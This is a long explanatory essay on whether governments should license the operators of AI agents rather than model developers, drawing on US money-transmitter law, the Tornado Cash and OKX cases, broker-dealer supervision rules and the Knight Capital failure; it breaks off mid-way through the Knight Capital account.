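# Licensing the operators of autonomous AI agents instead of regulating model developers

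## Developers, operators and what a licence does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions through software tools, with little human direction. It might reorder stock for a factory or move a customer's savings between accounts, and it might work for hours or weeks before anyone checks the result closely. Several companies are usually involved in an agent, so a government that wants to hold someone responsible for it has to choose among them. Much of the debate about AI regulation has concerned the model developer, the company that trains the underlying AI model. The alternative is to license the operator, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work, gives it its task, credentials and permissions, and can stop it. Governments have long licensed money transmitters and securities brokers in roughly this way. Whether this approach would work for AI agents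 depends on what operators can see and do, and on what a licence would add to the laws they already have to follow.

### From model to working agent

A trained model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot place an order or log in to anything. An agent provider turns it into a product by adding standing instructions, software tools the model can call (a browser, an email account, an order form) and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model until the task is done. The operator then supplies the specific details.

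A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and the agent reaches it over a network. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. A self-hosted agent's software runs on the operator's own machines, though it may still send every request to a hosted model.

Suppose a pump manufacturer wants an agent to reorder seals and bearings. One company trained the model. A software vendor built a purchasing agent around it and connected it to supplier catalogues. The manufacturer is the operator. It sets a budget of £20,000 a month, names the approved suppliers, and hands over a company card and a login to its stock system.

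One company can hold several of these roles. If the developer sells the purchasing agent itself, it is also the agent provider. If the manufacturer's engineers download an open-weight model and write the connections themselves, the manufacturer is both provider and operator, and the developer may never learn that the agent exists. A developer that uses its own agent to buy office supplies holds all three roles. So a rule for operators will sometimes bind a developer, and a rule for developers can miss an agent that someone else built from an open-weight model.

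Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders 4,000 seals instead of 400. The manufacturer can cancel the agent's card within a minute. The agent's vendor can add a check for all its customers that holds any order ten times the usual size. The developer can train the model to make fewer such mistakes wherever it is used, but not within days. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, the technology commentator Bovell holds the company that deployed the agent liable for a wrong order. If an attacker took over the agent, she would look at whose security failed, the company's or its supplier's. If the model itself is at fault, she finds liability "murkier", because AI companies tend to push it onto the businesses that use their models.

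### What a licence adds to liability

Liability is decided after the damage is done. A supplier who ships 4,000 seals and isn't paid can sue, and a court decides some months later. The threat of a lawsuit restrains a firm that expects to be found and has something to lose, but it does much less to restrain an operator who is anonymous, insolvent or abroad.

A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful without permission. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal to license the users of advanced AI, borrows a law dictionary's definition: a competent authority confers "the right to do some act which without such authorisation would be illegal". Operating without the licence is an offence even if nothing goes wrong. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, cites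 the English Ale Houses Act of 1552. The act made publicans answerable for disorder in their houses, including their customers' behaviour. An agent's operator would be in a fairly similar position, answering for conduct that he permits but does not carry out himself.

Under a licence, the pump manufacturer might have to show who owns it, name a person who can stop the agent, and demonstrate that the spending limit holds before the agent places its first order. While the agent runs, the firm would have other duties, such as reviewing unusual orders and reporting serious failures. It would also keep a log of the agent's actions and the instructions behind them, which an inspector could request without first proving that anyone was harmed. If the log showed serious enough problems, the regulator could add conditions to the licence, suspend it or withdraw it. A company can treat damages as a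 cost of doing business, but not withdrawal, which would end the business.

Registration is less demanding than licensing. The operator enters its name on an official list with little vetting beforehand, and the authority then knows who the operators are and whom to call. Some authorities can also remove a firm from the register. If others must then refuse to deal with that firm, registration has much of the force of a licence. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford essay that assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate proposals, cautions that AI rules tend to suffer from "regulatory mismatch". A register of operators would be a fair example if the aim were to prevent accidents, since a list of names does not make any agent safer. It is better suited to tracing an agent to its owner.

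A certificate is a written assurance that a product or person met some standard, and it is optional unless a law requires it. Several countries require by law that makers of medical devices be certified to ISO 13485, an international standard. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), a one-off certificate works poorly for agents because the certifier would have to foresee every setting an agent might work in and every tool it might use, including tools that did not exist at the time of the test. The commentary recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead, modelled on the rules for driving or practising medicine.

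An operator licence that consisted only of an entrance exam would fail for the same reason. The manufacturer's agent may be using a new supplier portal next month and running on a new model the month after. So the duties that continue after entry probably matter more for agents than the entry conditions, and they also cost a regulator the most to administer.

*The AI Driver's Licence* argues for licences but concedes that licensing has driven parts of some industries onto the black market, and that licences for florists and similar trades mostly restrict competition and raise prices. Wheeler's experience with the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, led him to see licences as a blunt instrument. Broadcasters' licences once carried expectations about fairness and diversity of voices, but the industry got these weakened or removed and kept its exclusive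 right to broadcast.

### Who should hold the licence

The best-known proposal for an AI licence would have required developers to hold one. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with power to take the licence away. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, soon made a similar case. The idea has precedents in aviation and medicine, where regulators examine and approve aircraft designs and new drugs before the public uses them. It also has practical appeal because very few companies train the most capable models.

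In February 2024, Brookings published Wheeler's objection to Altman's licensing proposal. He thought licensing would enrich incumbents by excluding competitors, and that people would get around it because anyone can copy an open model, whereas spectrum is scarce. He compared the likely result to pirate radio. One illegal station that the FCC shut down consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He liked two parts of Altman's proposal, common standards and a dedicated agency to enforce them, but wanted both to cover everyone who offers AI, not just a handful of large developers.

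The pirate argument is a good one, but it also counts against licensing operators. Someone running a downloaded model at home can ignore an operator's licence as easily as a developer's. Any advantage of licensing operators depends on what the agent needs from other people. A purchasing agent has to deal with a supplier and a payment company, and either can ask for a licence number before accepting the order. This counterparty refusal enforces the licence through the businesses on the other side of the transaction, so it is much less effective against an agent that needs only a network connection.

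A second camp would leave development alone and regulate use. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for how to make hammers. The firm says that rules on the mathematics of training burden small developers and do not change whether a fraudster is liable for fraud. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that the creator of a general-purpose model cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it, any more than the maker of a web browser can. He says that holding creators liable would therefore leave the field to big businesses with large legal teams. He would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

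The hammer comparison is weaker for agents than for chatbots. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so its operator may not have intended, or even known of, the one that did the damage. Regulating use also does not necessarily mean licensing. The Andreessen Horowitz version relies on existing law and on liability after a violation, so the pump manufacturer could start its agent without asking anyone for permission. An operator licence also places responsibility on the user, but it imposes requirements before anyone breaks the law.

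Supporters of use-based regulation also tend to overlook how many organisations it can cover. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* highlights the thesis that rules based on "use" or "risk" sound friendlier to markets but often end up with a far broader scope. The numbers support this, since a threshold on model capability covers a few companies, while a rule on use can cover every hospital, bank and pump manufacturer that switches an agent on. Partly for such reasons, a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating their models or how they are used.

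Two proposals would directly regulate the people who use AI systems. One of them, *The AI Driver's Licence*, would require anyone using a system in the EU AI Act's high-risk category to first take an online course and pass a test, a process lasting five to twelve hours. An international body such as ISO would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would carry out audits and impose punishments. Companies offering these systems would face penalties if they failed to check that each customer had a licence. The licence would be permanent unless new models required further training.

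The proposal aims mainly to prevent malicious use and accidents inside organisations. A course may well help prevent accidents, but it seems unlikely to deter fraudsters, who can pass a test like anyone else, though the identity check would make them easier to find afterwards. The licence also goes to an individual who has studied, and it doesn't require that person to monitor an agent weeks into its work, when problems with long deployments are likely to arise.

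Bovell's proposed licence links an agent to somebody with a verified identity. She imagines a licensing body called BISA, an AI counterpart to the card network Visa. A person would prove his identity to BISA, much as he would to open a bank account, and then answer for what his licensed agent does. An airline selling the agent a ticket would have to check that the licence is valid. BISA could revoke the licence for fraud, or shut the agent down if attackers had taken it over. A company with 100,000 agents would need a corporate licence, rather than one for each agent, to cover those that handle high-value transactions or negotiate outside the firm. The pump manufacturer's agent would probably fall under such a licence.

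Only agents that handle money or contracts would need a licence, so those that fill in forms or help to debug code would not. This keeps the scheme to a manageable size, but an agent can do serious damage without handling either. A debugging agent with broad access to a company's systems, for example, could delete the company's records.

### The position in late 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have a general licence for operating AI agents in force as of early December 2026, but older licensing law applies to agents when they enter a licensed trade. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gave the clearest statement of this in *Our approach to Agentic AI (2026)*, published in November for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that once an agent goes beyond giving information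 and starts to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, the firm behind it must work out which activities need the FCA's permission. Describing itself as a technology provider does not exempt the firm.

"The firm behind it" can mean the firm that runs the agent or the firm that sold it. When a bank runs an agent in its own business, the bank is the operator, and it and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the AI. When a consumer gives a personal agent his bank login, he is the operator in the ordinary sense, but the company that sold him the agent would need the permission. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments ordered by agents at all. This comes close to inviting counterparties to refuse agents, although they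 have no list of licensed agents to check.

Britain has shown little interest in adding a new regime to these rules. The Mills Review, which examined AI in financial services for the FCA, did not recommend AI-specific regulation and judged the current framework a strong foundation, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) noted in July. In California, Rohit Chopra, who heads the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency, also said in November that existing licensing rules still apply when a company uses AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026).

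Estonia has come nearest to something new with its plan for a register. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI 'ID codes' to govern autonomous agents* (2026) reports that in June the government presented "ID codes" for agents as a way to automate work without giving an agent access to all of a person's data. The draft links each code to a person in a shared register, so that authorities can check on whose behalf an agent is acting. At first it covered companies and allowed several agents per person. By October the government had limited it to individuals with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). That change excludes the pump manufacturer and every other business.

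Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital state, sent in eleven pages of criticism. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, pointed out that registration alone does not secure an agent. He warned that an agent with broad authority could lower the overall level of security unless its authentication and signatures were as strong as those of a national ID card. No ministry had endorsed the draft by the deadline. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November, though cabinet approval does not make it law. In the United States, a bill in Congress would set up a registry of agent providers. Like the Estonian bill, it would create a list rather than a licence for operators.

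Because there is so little law to judge by, the case for licensing operators rests on comparison with other trades and on two tests. The first is who can observe and control the agent while it works. The pump manufacturer sees the orders arrive and holds the payment card. The developer of a hosted model can see what passes through the model but not what is delivered, and the developer of an open-weight model may see nothing. The second test is whom a regulator can reach. A British inspector can enter a factory in Leeds whatever model it uses and wherever that model came from, but has no such power over an operator abroad whose agent emails British suppliers.

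## Money transmitters: a licence for whoever controls the funds

American law treats a business as a money transmitter if it accepts money from one person and sends it on to another person or place. Western Union is a familiar example, as are many payment apps and crypto exchanges. The firm that handles customers' money needs the licence, while the company that wrote its software usually does not. This makes money transmission a fairly close precedent for licensing the operators of AI agents. The licensing rules already affect some of these operators, because agents have begun to pay for things.

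### What a transmitter has to do

A new transmitter must register within 180 days of opening with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the federal rules against money laundering, and renew every two years. FinCEN lists the firm without vetting it first, so the vetting falls to the states. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Fenwick, write in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that a transmitter needs a licence in every state where it operates. State officials check the backgrounds of its owners and senior managers before granting one.

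State laws differ, so regulators and industry experts drafted a common text, the Money Transmission Modernization Act. CSBS (2026), the association of state bank supervisors, counts 31 states that have enacted it in full or in part. Firms with a licence in at least one of those states account for 99% of reported money transmission. That figure somewhat overstates the act's reach, since it includes the business those firms do in states that have not adopted the act. CSBS also acknowledges that uneven adoption and interpretation have led examiners to apply the act differently.

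Under the model act, a licensee must keep a minimum net worth and buy a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay if the firm defaults. It must also hold safe assets, such as cash and US government debt, worth at least as much as the customer money it has not yet delivered. If the firm fails, those assets go to its customers ahead of other creditors.

Federal law also requires an anti-money-laundering programme with written controls, a named compliance officer, staff training and an independent review. When a transaction of $2,000 or more looks suspicious, the firm generally has 30 days to report it to FinCEN and may not tip off the customer. State examiners can inspect the firm's books, and the Internal Revenue Service checks its compliance with the federal rules. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to relax enforcement. Under the proposal, regulators could act against a firm for running an established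 programme badly only if the failures were "significant or systemic", according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026).

Section 1960 of the federal criminal code provides for up to five years in prison for anyone who knowingly runs or owns an unlicensed money transmitting business. A business counts as unlicensed if it operates without a state licence where the state makes that an offence, and prosecutors need not show that the defendant knew a licence was required. A business also counts if it fails to register with FinCEN, or if it transmits money that the defendant knows to be the proceeds of crime or intended to support crime. The rule on criminal money can apply even to a business that holds every licence.

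Prosecutors use section 1960 against very small operators as well as large firms. Mustafa Goklu swapped cash and bitcoin in person for a commission, and several of his deals were with an undercover agent. The federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction in April 2026. As Gibson Dunn explains, the court held that bitcoin counts as "funds" and that funds reach "another location" when they move from one wallet to another, physical or digital.

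Banks do much of the everyday enforcement. In 2005 federal regulators told them to confirm a transmitter's registration and state licences when opening an account for it, so an unlicensed firm has trouble getting access to dollars. This counterparty refusal works because almost every transmitter needs a bank, but it has become politically sensitive. Gibson Dunn cites June 2026 news reports that federal prosecutors had subpoenaed several of the largest banks, asking whether they had dropped clients for political reasons. A bank that turns away an unlicensed transmitter can point to a legal requirement, but it would have a weaker justification for refusing a customer simply because AI agents run the customer's business.

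### Authorised delegates

A licensed remittance company can take in cash through shops without getting a separate licence for each one. It appoints each shop by written contract as an authorised delegate, which can then transmit money in its name. The licensee has to investigate the shop beforehand, give it written procedures and keep it on a list that FinCEN can request. A shop that acts only as a delegate does not register with FinCEN itself. If a customer hands the shopkeeper $300 to send abroad and the shopkeeper pockets it, the licensee still owes the transfer.

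A similar arrangement might ease one of the main difficulties with licensing agent operators, their number. A vendor of purchasing agents could hold the licence and be responsible for the thousands of small firms that use its product, which would give it a reason to check who they were and cut off the careless ones. The comparison is loose because every shop in a remittance network provides much the same service under the same procedures, while an agent vendor's customers may give their agents different tasks and permissions.

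### The formulas, worked for a $200 million firm

The model act sets a minimum tangible net worth, meaning assets minus liabilities, excluding intangible assets such as goodwill. The minimum is $100,000 or an amount based on total assets, whichever is greater. The asset-based amount is 3% of the first $100 million, 2% of the next $900 million and 0.5% of anything above $1 billion. Wisconsin has adopted the formula, and its financial regulator, Wisconsin DFI, describes the asset-based amount as the sum of these tiers.

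| Total assets | Calculation | Minimum tangible net worth |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3% is $60,000, which is below the floor | $100,000 |
| $200 million | $3 million + $2 million | $5 million |
| $2 billion | $3 million + $18 million + $5 million | $26 million |

The firm with $200 million in assets therefore needs a cushion of 2.5%, the one with $2 billion needs 1.3%, and the smallest needs 5%. The floor matters most to start-ups. A young software company may find it harder to meet than its balance sheet suggests, because goodwill and other intangibles do not count.

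Each state sets its bond separately, based on the firm's average daily liability there over the last full three-month period. This liability is the money that customers in the state have handed over and the firm has not yet delivered. The bond equals that average, with a minimum of $100,000 and a maximum of $500,000. If the $200 million firm owed customers in one state $4 million on an average day, its bond there would be $500,000.

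The bond falls to $100,000, whatever the liability, when a firm's tangible net worth exceeds 10% of its total assets. The $200 million firm would need a tangible net worth of more than $20 million to qualify, over four times its legal minimum. If all 31 states had kept the model formula and the firm reached the cap in each, its bonds would total $15.5 million, or $3.1 million if it qualified for the lower bond.

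Even the full $500,000 bond is small next to $4 million of undelivered money. The safe assets are the customers' main protection, and the bond is there in case those assets turn out to be missing. The calculation depends on how much money the firm holds or owes. That is a poor measure of the damage most agents could do, so a general operator licence would need some other basis for setting capital or insurance.

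### Where the operator ends and the software author begins

FinCEN drew its line between operators and software suppliers in guidance on virtual currency in May 2019. For a business that stands between an owner and his money, it considers four questions:

- Who owns the value?
- Where is the value kept?
- Does the owner deal directly with the payment system on which the currency runs?
- Does the intermediary have "total independent control" over the value?

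Whoever knows a crypto wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet. A company that keeps its customers' keys and moves their currency when they ask is a money transmitter, but a company that supplies an app and leaves the keys on the customer's phone is not. Some wallets need two keys for each payment, one held by the customer and one by the company. If the company only adds the second key, FinCEN does not regard it as a transmitter, because it cannot spend the money alone.

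FinCEN applied the same reasoning to services that hide where a payment came from. It treats someone who accepts coins and sends them on in disguised form as a transmitter, but describes someone who only supplies the software as "engaged in trade", like any other seller of tools. The guidance also covers programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Writing such a program does not make the author a transmitter, even if its purpose is financial. But if the program accepts and transmits value, the transmitter rules can apply to the people who own or operate it, and an author who uses it to run a transmission business needs to register.

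FinCEN based this on its treatment of bitcoin kiosks, the machines in shops that sell crypto for cash. A kiosk works unattended, but its owner-operator is legally responsible for it. State regulators also hold operators responsible. Gibson Dunn reports that Connecticut brought proceedings against the kiosk company Bitcoin Depot in 2026, partly over its failure to verify who owned the wallets its machines paid into. An AI agent is far more flexible than a kiosk and makes more of the decisions, but that seems a poor reason to exempt its operator from the duty.

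Lawyers have turned the guidance into a quick test for new products. Taft's *Fastest Route to Market*, a guide for financial start-ups, asks who holds the private keys, who can move the asset alone and on whose behalf. It warns that two products that look identical on screen can have different legal status, and that adding a feature after launch, such as currency exchange, can change a company's legal position. This is a particular risk with agents, because a vendor can give one a new tool in an afternoon.

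### Tornado Cash

This line was hardest to draw for Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that broke the visible link between the sender of a payment and its recipient. A user paid a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a pool shared with many other people, and attached a cryptographic fingerprint of a secret. Later he could withdraw 10 ether to a new address by proving mathematically that he knew the secret behind one of the deposits, without showing which one. The program recorded a marker for each withdrawal so that nobody could use the same deposit twice.

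Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched it in 2019. In May 2020 they gave up the power to alter the pools, after which no one could change the programs, block a user or take the deposits. They still maintained a website through which most people used the service. The pools look like software under FinCEN's four questions, because only the user had the secret needed to withdraw their money, while the website looks more like a business.

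In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash under sanctions, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder a large part of the more than $7 billion that had passed through it. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit sided with them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allows the government to block the "property" of foreign persons, and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The court did not decide whether the people behind the software had run a money transmission business.

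That issue arose in Storm's criminal case in New York, where his lawyers argued that he could not be a transmitter without control over the funds. Prosecutors replied that section 1960 covers "transferring" funds, and compared this to a frying pan, which transfers heat without controlling it. Judge Katherine Polk Failla agreed in September 2024 that the section does not require control and let the case go to trial. On this reading, a developer could satisfy FinCEN's guidance and still commit the federal crime.

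In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. The verdict had little to do with licences, though, because prosecutors had dropped the claim that Storm should have registered with FinCEN and relied instead on the part of section 1960 that bans knowingly transmitting criminal money. The conviction is therefore better evidence about the risk of continuing to run a service after learning that criminals use it than about the risk of publishing code.

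The Justice Department had already begun to retreat. In April 2025 its deputy head, Todd Blanche, told prosecutors in a memo to stop pursuing exchanges, mixers and wallets for what their users did or for unwitting breaches of the rules. Two weeks after the Storm verdict Matthew Galeotti, then head of the department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime". He added that the division would not approve new charges under the criminal-money branch against third parties if the software was truly decentralised, only automated payments between users, and gave the third party no custody or control. This charging policy brought the department close to FinCEN's position, but a later administration can withdraw it.

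Prosecutors continued with the cases they had already brought. The two developers of Samourai Wallet, another privacy tool whose users kept their own keys, pleaded guilty under section 1960 in July 2025 and went to prison. Their lawyers had discovered that, months before the indictment, FinCEN staff told prosecutors Samourai probably did not count as a transmitter because it never took custody of users' money.

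Storm has asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a retrial on the two undecided charges. In their case against him, they now cite a September ruling in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the Bitcoin Fog mixing service. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that prosecutors had adequately tied Sterlingov's conduct to Washington and linked him to the service with reliable forensic evidence. Bitcoin Fog, though, took its customers' coins into its own wallets, so it would have counted as a money transmitter under FinCEN's test.

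Congress could settle the matter with the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which in its original form would exempt from the transmitter rules developers who cannot control their users' funds. The act is part of a much larger crypto bill, the CLARITY Act. Ng (2026), in *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*, reported that the 635-page version of September 2026 changed the developer provisions. Two days after its release, the Senate failed to advance the bill, with Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). In mid-November, Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, still treated passage before January as an open question. If the bill does not pass by then, it lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

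### Agents that pay

Suppose the pump manufacturer has an American subsidiary whose agent buys seals and bearings in the United States. Whether anyone needs a transmitter licence depends on how the agent pays.

In the simplest arrangement, the subsidiary gives the agent a card token, a substitute card number that the card network can restrict to certain sellers or amounts. When the agent orders $3,000 of seals, the card issuer pays the supplier through the network. The subsidiary needs no licence because it is spending its own money. The agent's vendor only passes on an instruction, so it probably needs none either. Klungness and colleagues place a tool like this among those least likely to require a licence, provided that the vendor cannot redirect, withhold or delay the payment.

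Most customers would want the vendor to have that power, if only to catch a mistake like the order for 4,000 seals. But Klungness and colleagues warn that a platform may need a licence if it can pause or redirect payments under its own risk rules, even to prevent fraud, and they consider it unclear how federal and state authorities will resolve this. FinCEN's phrase "total independent control" suggests that a power to pause is not enough to require federal registration. The Uniform Law Commission's 2017 model law for virtual currency businesses, however, defines control to include the power to "prevent indefinitely" a transaction. A vendor that holds the second of two keys could therefore avoid federal registration but still need a licence in a state that uses this definition.

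The control test thus gives vendors a reason to remove a safety feature, the ability to stop payments, because having less control makes their legal position safer. A general licence for agent operators should not create this incentive. It would do better to apply to the operator and require the ability to stop the agent.

The position is clearer if the vendor holds customers' money. If each customer deposits $20,000 at the start of the month and the agent pays suppliers out of the combined balance, the vendor is accepting money from one person and sending it to another, even if it calls the product a shopping assistant. It would have to register with FinCEN, get licences in the states where it operates, and meet the net-worth, bond and safe-asset rules. The subsidiary, as the operator, would still have none of these obligations.

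A vendor could avoid needing its own licence by leaving the money with a bank or licensed transmitter and only sending instructions, or by becoming a licensee's authorised delegate. Many states also exempt a business that collects payments as the seller's appointed agent, because the buyer is treated as having paid once that business receives the money. But a purchasing agent acts for the buyer, so the vendor would need a contract with each supplier to qualify for the exemption.

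The hardest case is an agent with its own crypto wallet. Coinbase's x402 protocol, for instance, lets software pay for services in digital currency without a card or bank account. If the subsidiary puts $20,000 in the wallet and the agent spends it on the subsidiary's orders, the subsidiary is a user of the currency under FinCEN's rules, and users do not need a licence. If the vendor keeps a copy of the private key and can spend the money alone, the vendor starts to look like a custodian. If the agent offers to move money for strangers, whoever operates it is running a transmission business, much like the owner of a bitcoin kiosk.

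Licensing requirements also vary by state. Wisconsin left the virtual currency provisions out of its version of the model act and does not license companies that deal only in virtual currency. If a transaction also involves ordinary money, the firm may need a licence, depending on how the deal is structured. An agent's vendor that pays only in crypto could therefore operate in Wisconsin without a licence, but might need one if it adds bank transfers.

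An agent could also generate its own key inside secure hardware and never reveal it. FinCEN would presumably look for the person who started the agent, but that person might be unable to stop the payments or recover the money, much as Tornado Cash's founders could not alter the pools. The regulator would then be supervising a licence holder who has no control over the funds. The proposed AI AGENT Act tries to address this problem with capital requirements for agents without an owner.

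Regulators could also act through the companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of the dollar. Under rules that the Treasury and bank regulators proposed in 2026, issuers would have to verify the identity of customers who deal with them directly. An agent that received its stablecoins from another wallet would not be such a customer, so the issuer might never learn who operates it.

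A transmitter licence would also leave open who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Federal law protects consumers against unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts. Klungness and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account authorises everything the agent then does with it. AP2, a payment protocol led by Google, is meant to resolve this with digitally signed records of what the user asked for and which purchase he approved. No court has yet ruled on whether such records are enough. Examiners could at least inspect them, and many agent operators could not now give examiners anything to inspect.

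### Reaching an exchange abroad

OKX, a crypto exchange that operated through a company in the Seychelles, had officially barred American customers since 2017. In February 2025 it pleaded guilty in New York to running an unlicensed money transmitting business. It admitted that it had sought out and served customers in the United States from 2018 until at least early 2024 without registering with FinCEN. Prosecutors quoted an employee who advised an American to name the United Arab Emirates as his country and make up an identity number. OKX agreed to forfeit $420.3 million and pay a fine of $84.4 million. Prosecutors said that customers had used the exchange for more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions and criminal proceeds.

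Since 2011 FinCEN's rules have covered a transmitter "wherever located" if it does substantial business in the United States, so the case did not depend on where OKX kept its servers or who wrote its trading software. OKX's own customer records could show that it did enough American business. The company also had a good deal to lose, because it wanted to enter the American market legally. It opened there two months after the plea. Similar pressure had worked on other exchanges. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion in 2023, and KuCoin paid nearly $300 million in January 2025 and promised to leave the United States for at least two years.

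Even so, OKX had served Americans illegally for about six years, and its size made it easy to find. A small operator who runs an agent from a rented server abroad and pays in crypto may have no American bank or staff, and no plans to expand into the United States. American prosecutors could charge him under section 1960 if his agent moved money for people in the United States, but they would have much less leverage over him.

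## Broker-dealers: a duty to supervise people and trading software

The rules for money transmitters mostly cover who holds customers' money and whether enough of it is there. American securities law adds a duty to supervise both the people who trade and the software they use. A broker buys and sells securities for customers, and a dealer trades for its own account. Many firms do both, so the law regulates them together as broker-dealers. These firms have used automatic trading systems for decades, and regulators have had to work out what a licensed firm must do when its software acts faster than anyone can watch.

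### Registration, exams and named supervisors

A broker-dealer registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Nearly every firm that deals with the public must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices its members under SEC oversight. Unlike FinCEN, FINRA reviews each applicant's business plan, capital and supervisory arrangements, and can reject the firm or limit its activities.

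The firm's staff have to qualify as well. Someone who wants to sell shares to the public must pass a general exam on the securities industry and a second exam for the particular job. A firm must sponsor them for the second. Supervisors, called principals, must pass another exam. Unlike the permit proposed in *The AI Driver's Licence*, a broker's qualification counts only while they work for a registered firm that supervises them, and it generally lapses after two years away from the industry unless they keep up their training.

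FINRA's Rule 3110 governs supervision. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report, summarizes the rule as a duty to have a "reasonably designed supervisory system" that suits the firm's business. The firm writes down its procedures, names a principal for each line of business and assigns every registered person to a supervisor. Principals review transactions and record their reviews, and the firm inspects its offices regularly. The firm can divide these tasks among qualified staff but keeps final responsibility.

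Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can penalise a supervisor who took no part in the misconduct if he failed reasonably to supervise someone who broke the securities laws. He has a defence if the firm had procedures that should have caught the violation and he followed them without reason to think they were failing. In April 1991 senior executives at Salomon Brothers learned that the head of its government bond desk, Paul Mozer, had submitted a false bid of about $3 billion at a Treasury auction. They left him in charge of the desk for months. In 1992 the SEC fined three of the executives, including the chairman, John Gutfreund, and permanently barred Gutfreund from serving as chairman or chief executive of a broker-dealer.

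This part of the Act would be awkward to apply to an AI agent, because it concerns the failure to supervise another person, and an agent is not legally a person. If an agent broke the securities laws with no employee behind it, the SEC would probably have to charge the firm directly with the violation. That is harder for fraud and most kinds of market manipulation, where the SEC generally has to prove intent or recklessness. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace intent when no person is behind a financial crime. A duty to maintain certain controls largely avoids the problem, because a violation depends on whether the firm had those controls.

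### Limits that apply before an order reaches the market

Some brokers used to let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification, without the broker checking them. Traders called this naked access. The SEC ended it with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that give their customers access.

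Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's systems must check each order before it goes out. They must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent mistakes, such as an order with an abnormal price or size or a duplicate of an earlier one. The broker must allow only approved people and accounts to reach the trading system, and its surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of each trade.

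Suppose a broker sets a limit of $10 million for an investment fund. The fund has bought $7 million of shares and has $2 million of orders waiting. If it sends another $1.5 million order, the total would reach $10.5 million, so the broker's system rejects the order. The broker does not need to know why the fund wants the shares or whether the fund's software is working properly.

These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the fund cannot run them on its own computers, where a trader could raise the limits. The broker may hand over some of the regulatory checks, but only by written contract to another registered broker-dealer that is closer to the end customer. It may not hand over the financial limits. If the other firm gets the checks wrong, the first broker is still responsible. A broker can buy the checking software from an outside vendor as long as the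 broker controls it.

At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker-dealer in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traced the fault back almost a decade.

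Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, the old code would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

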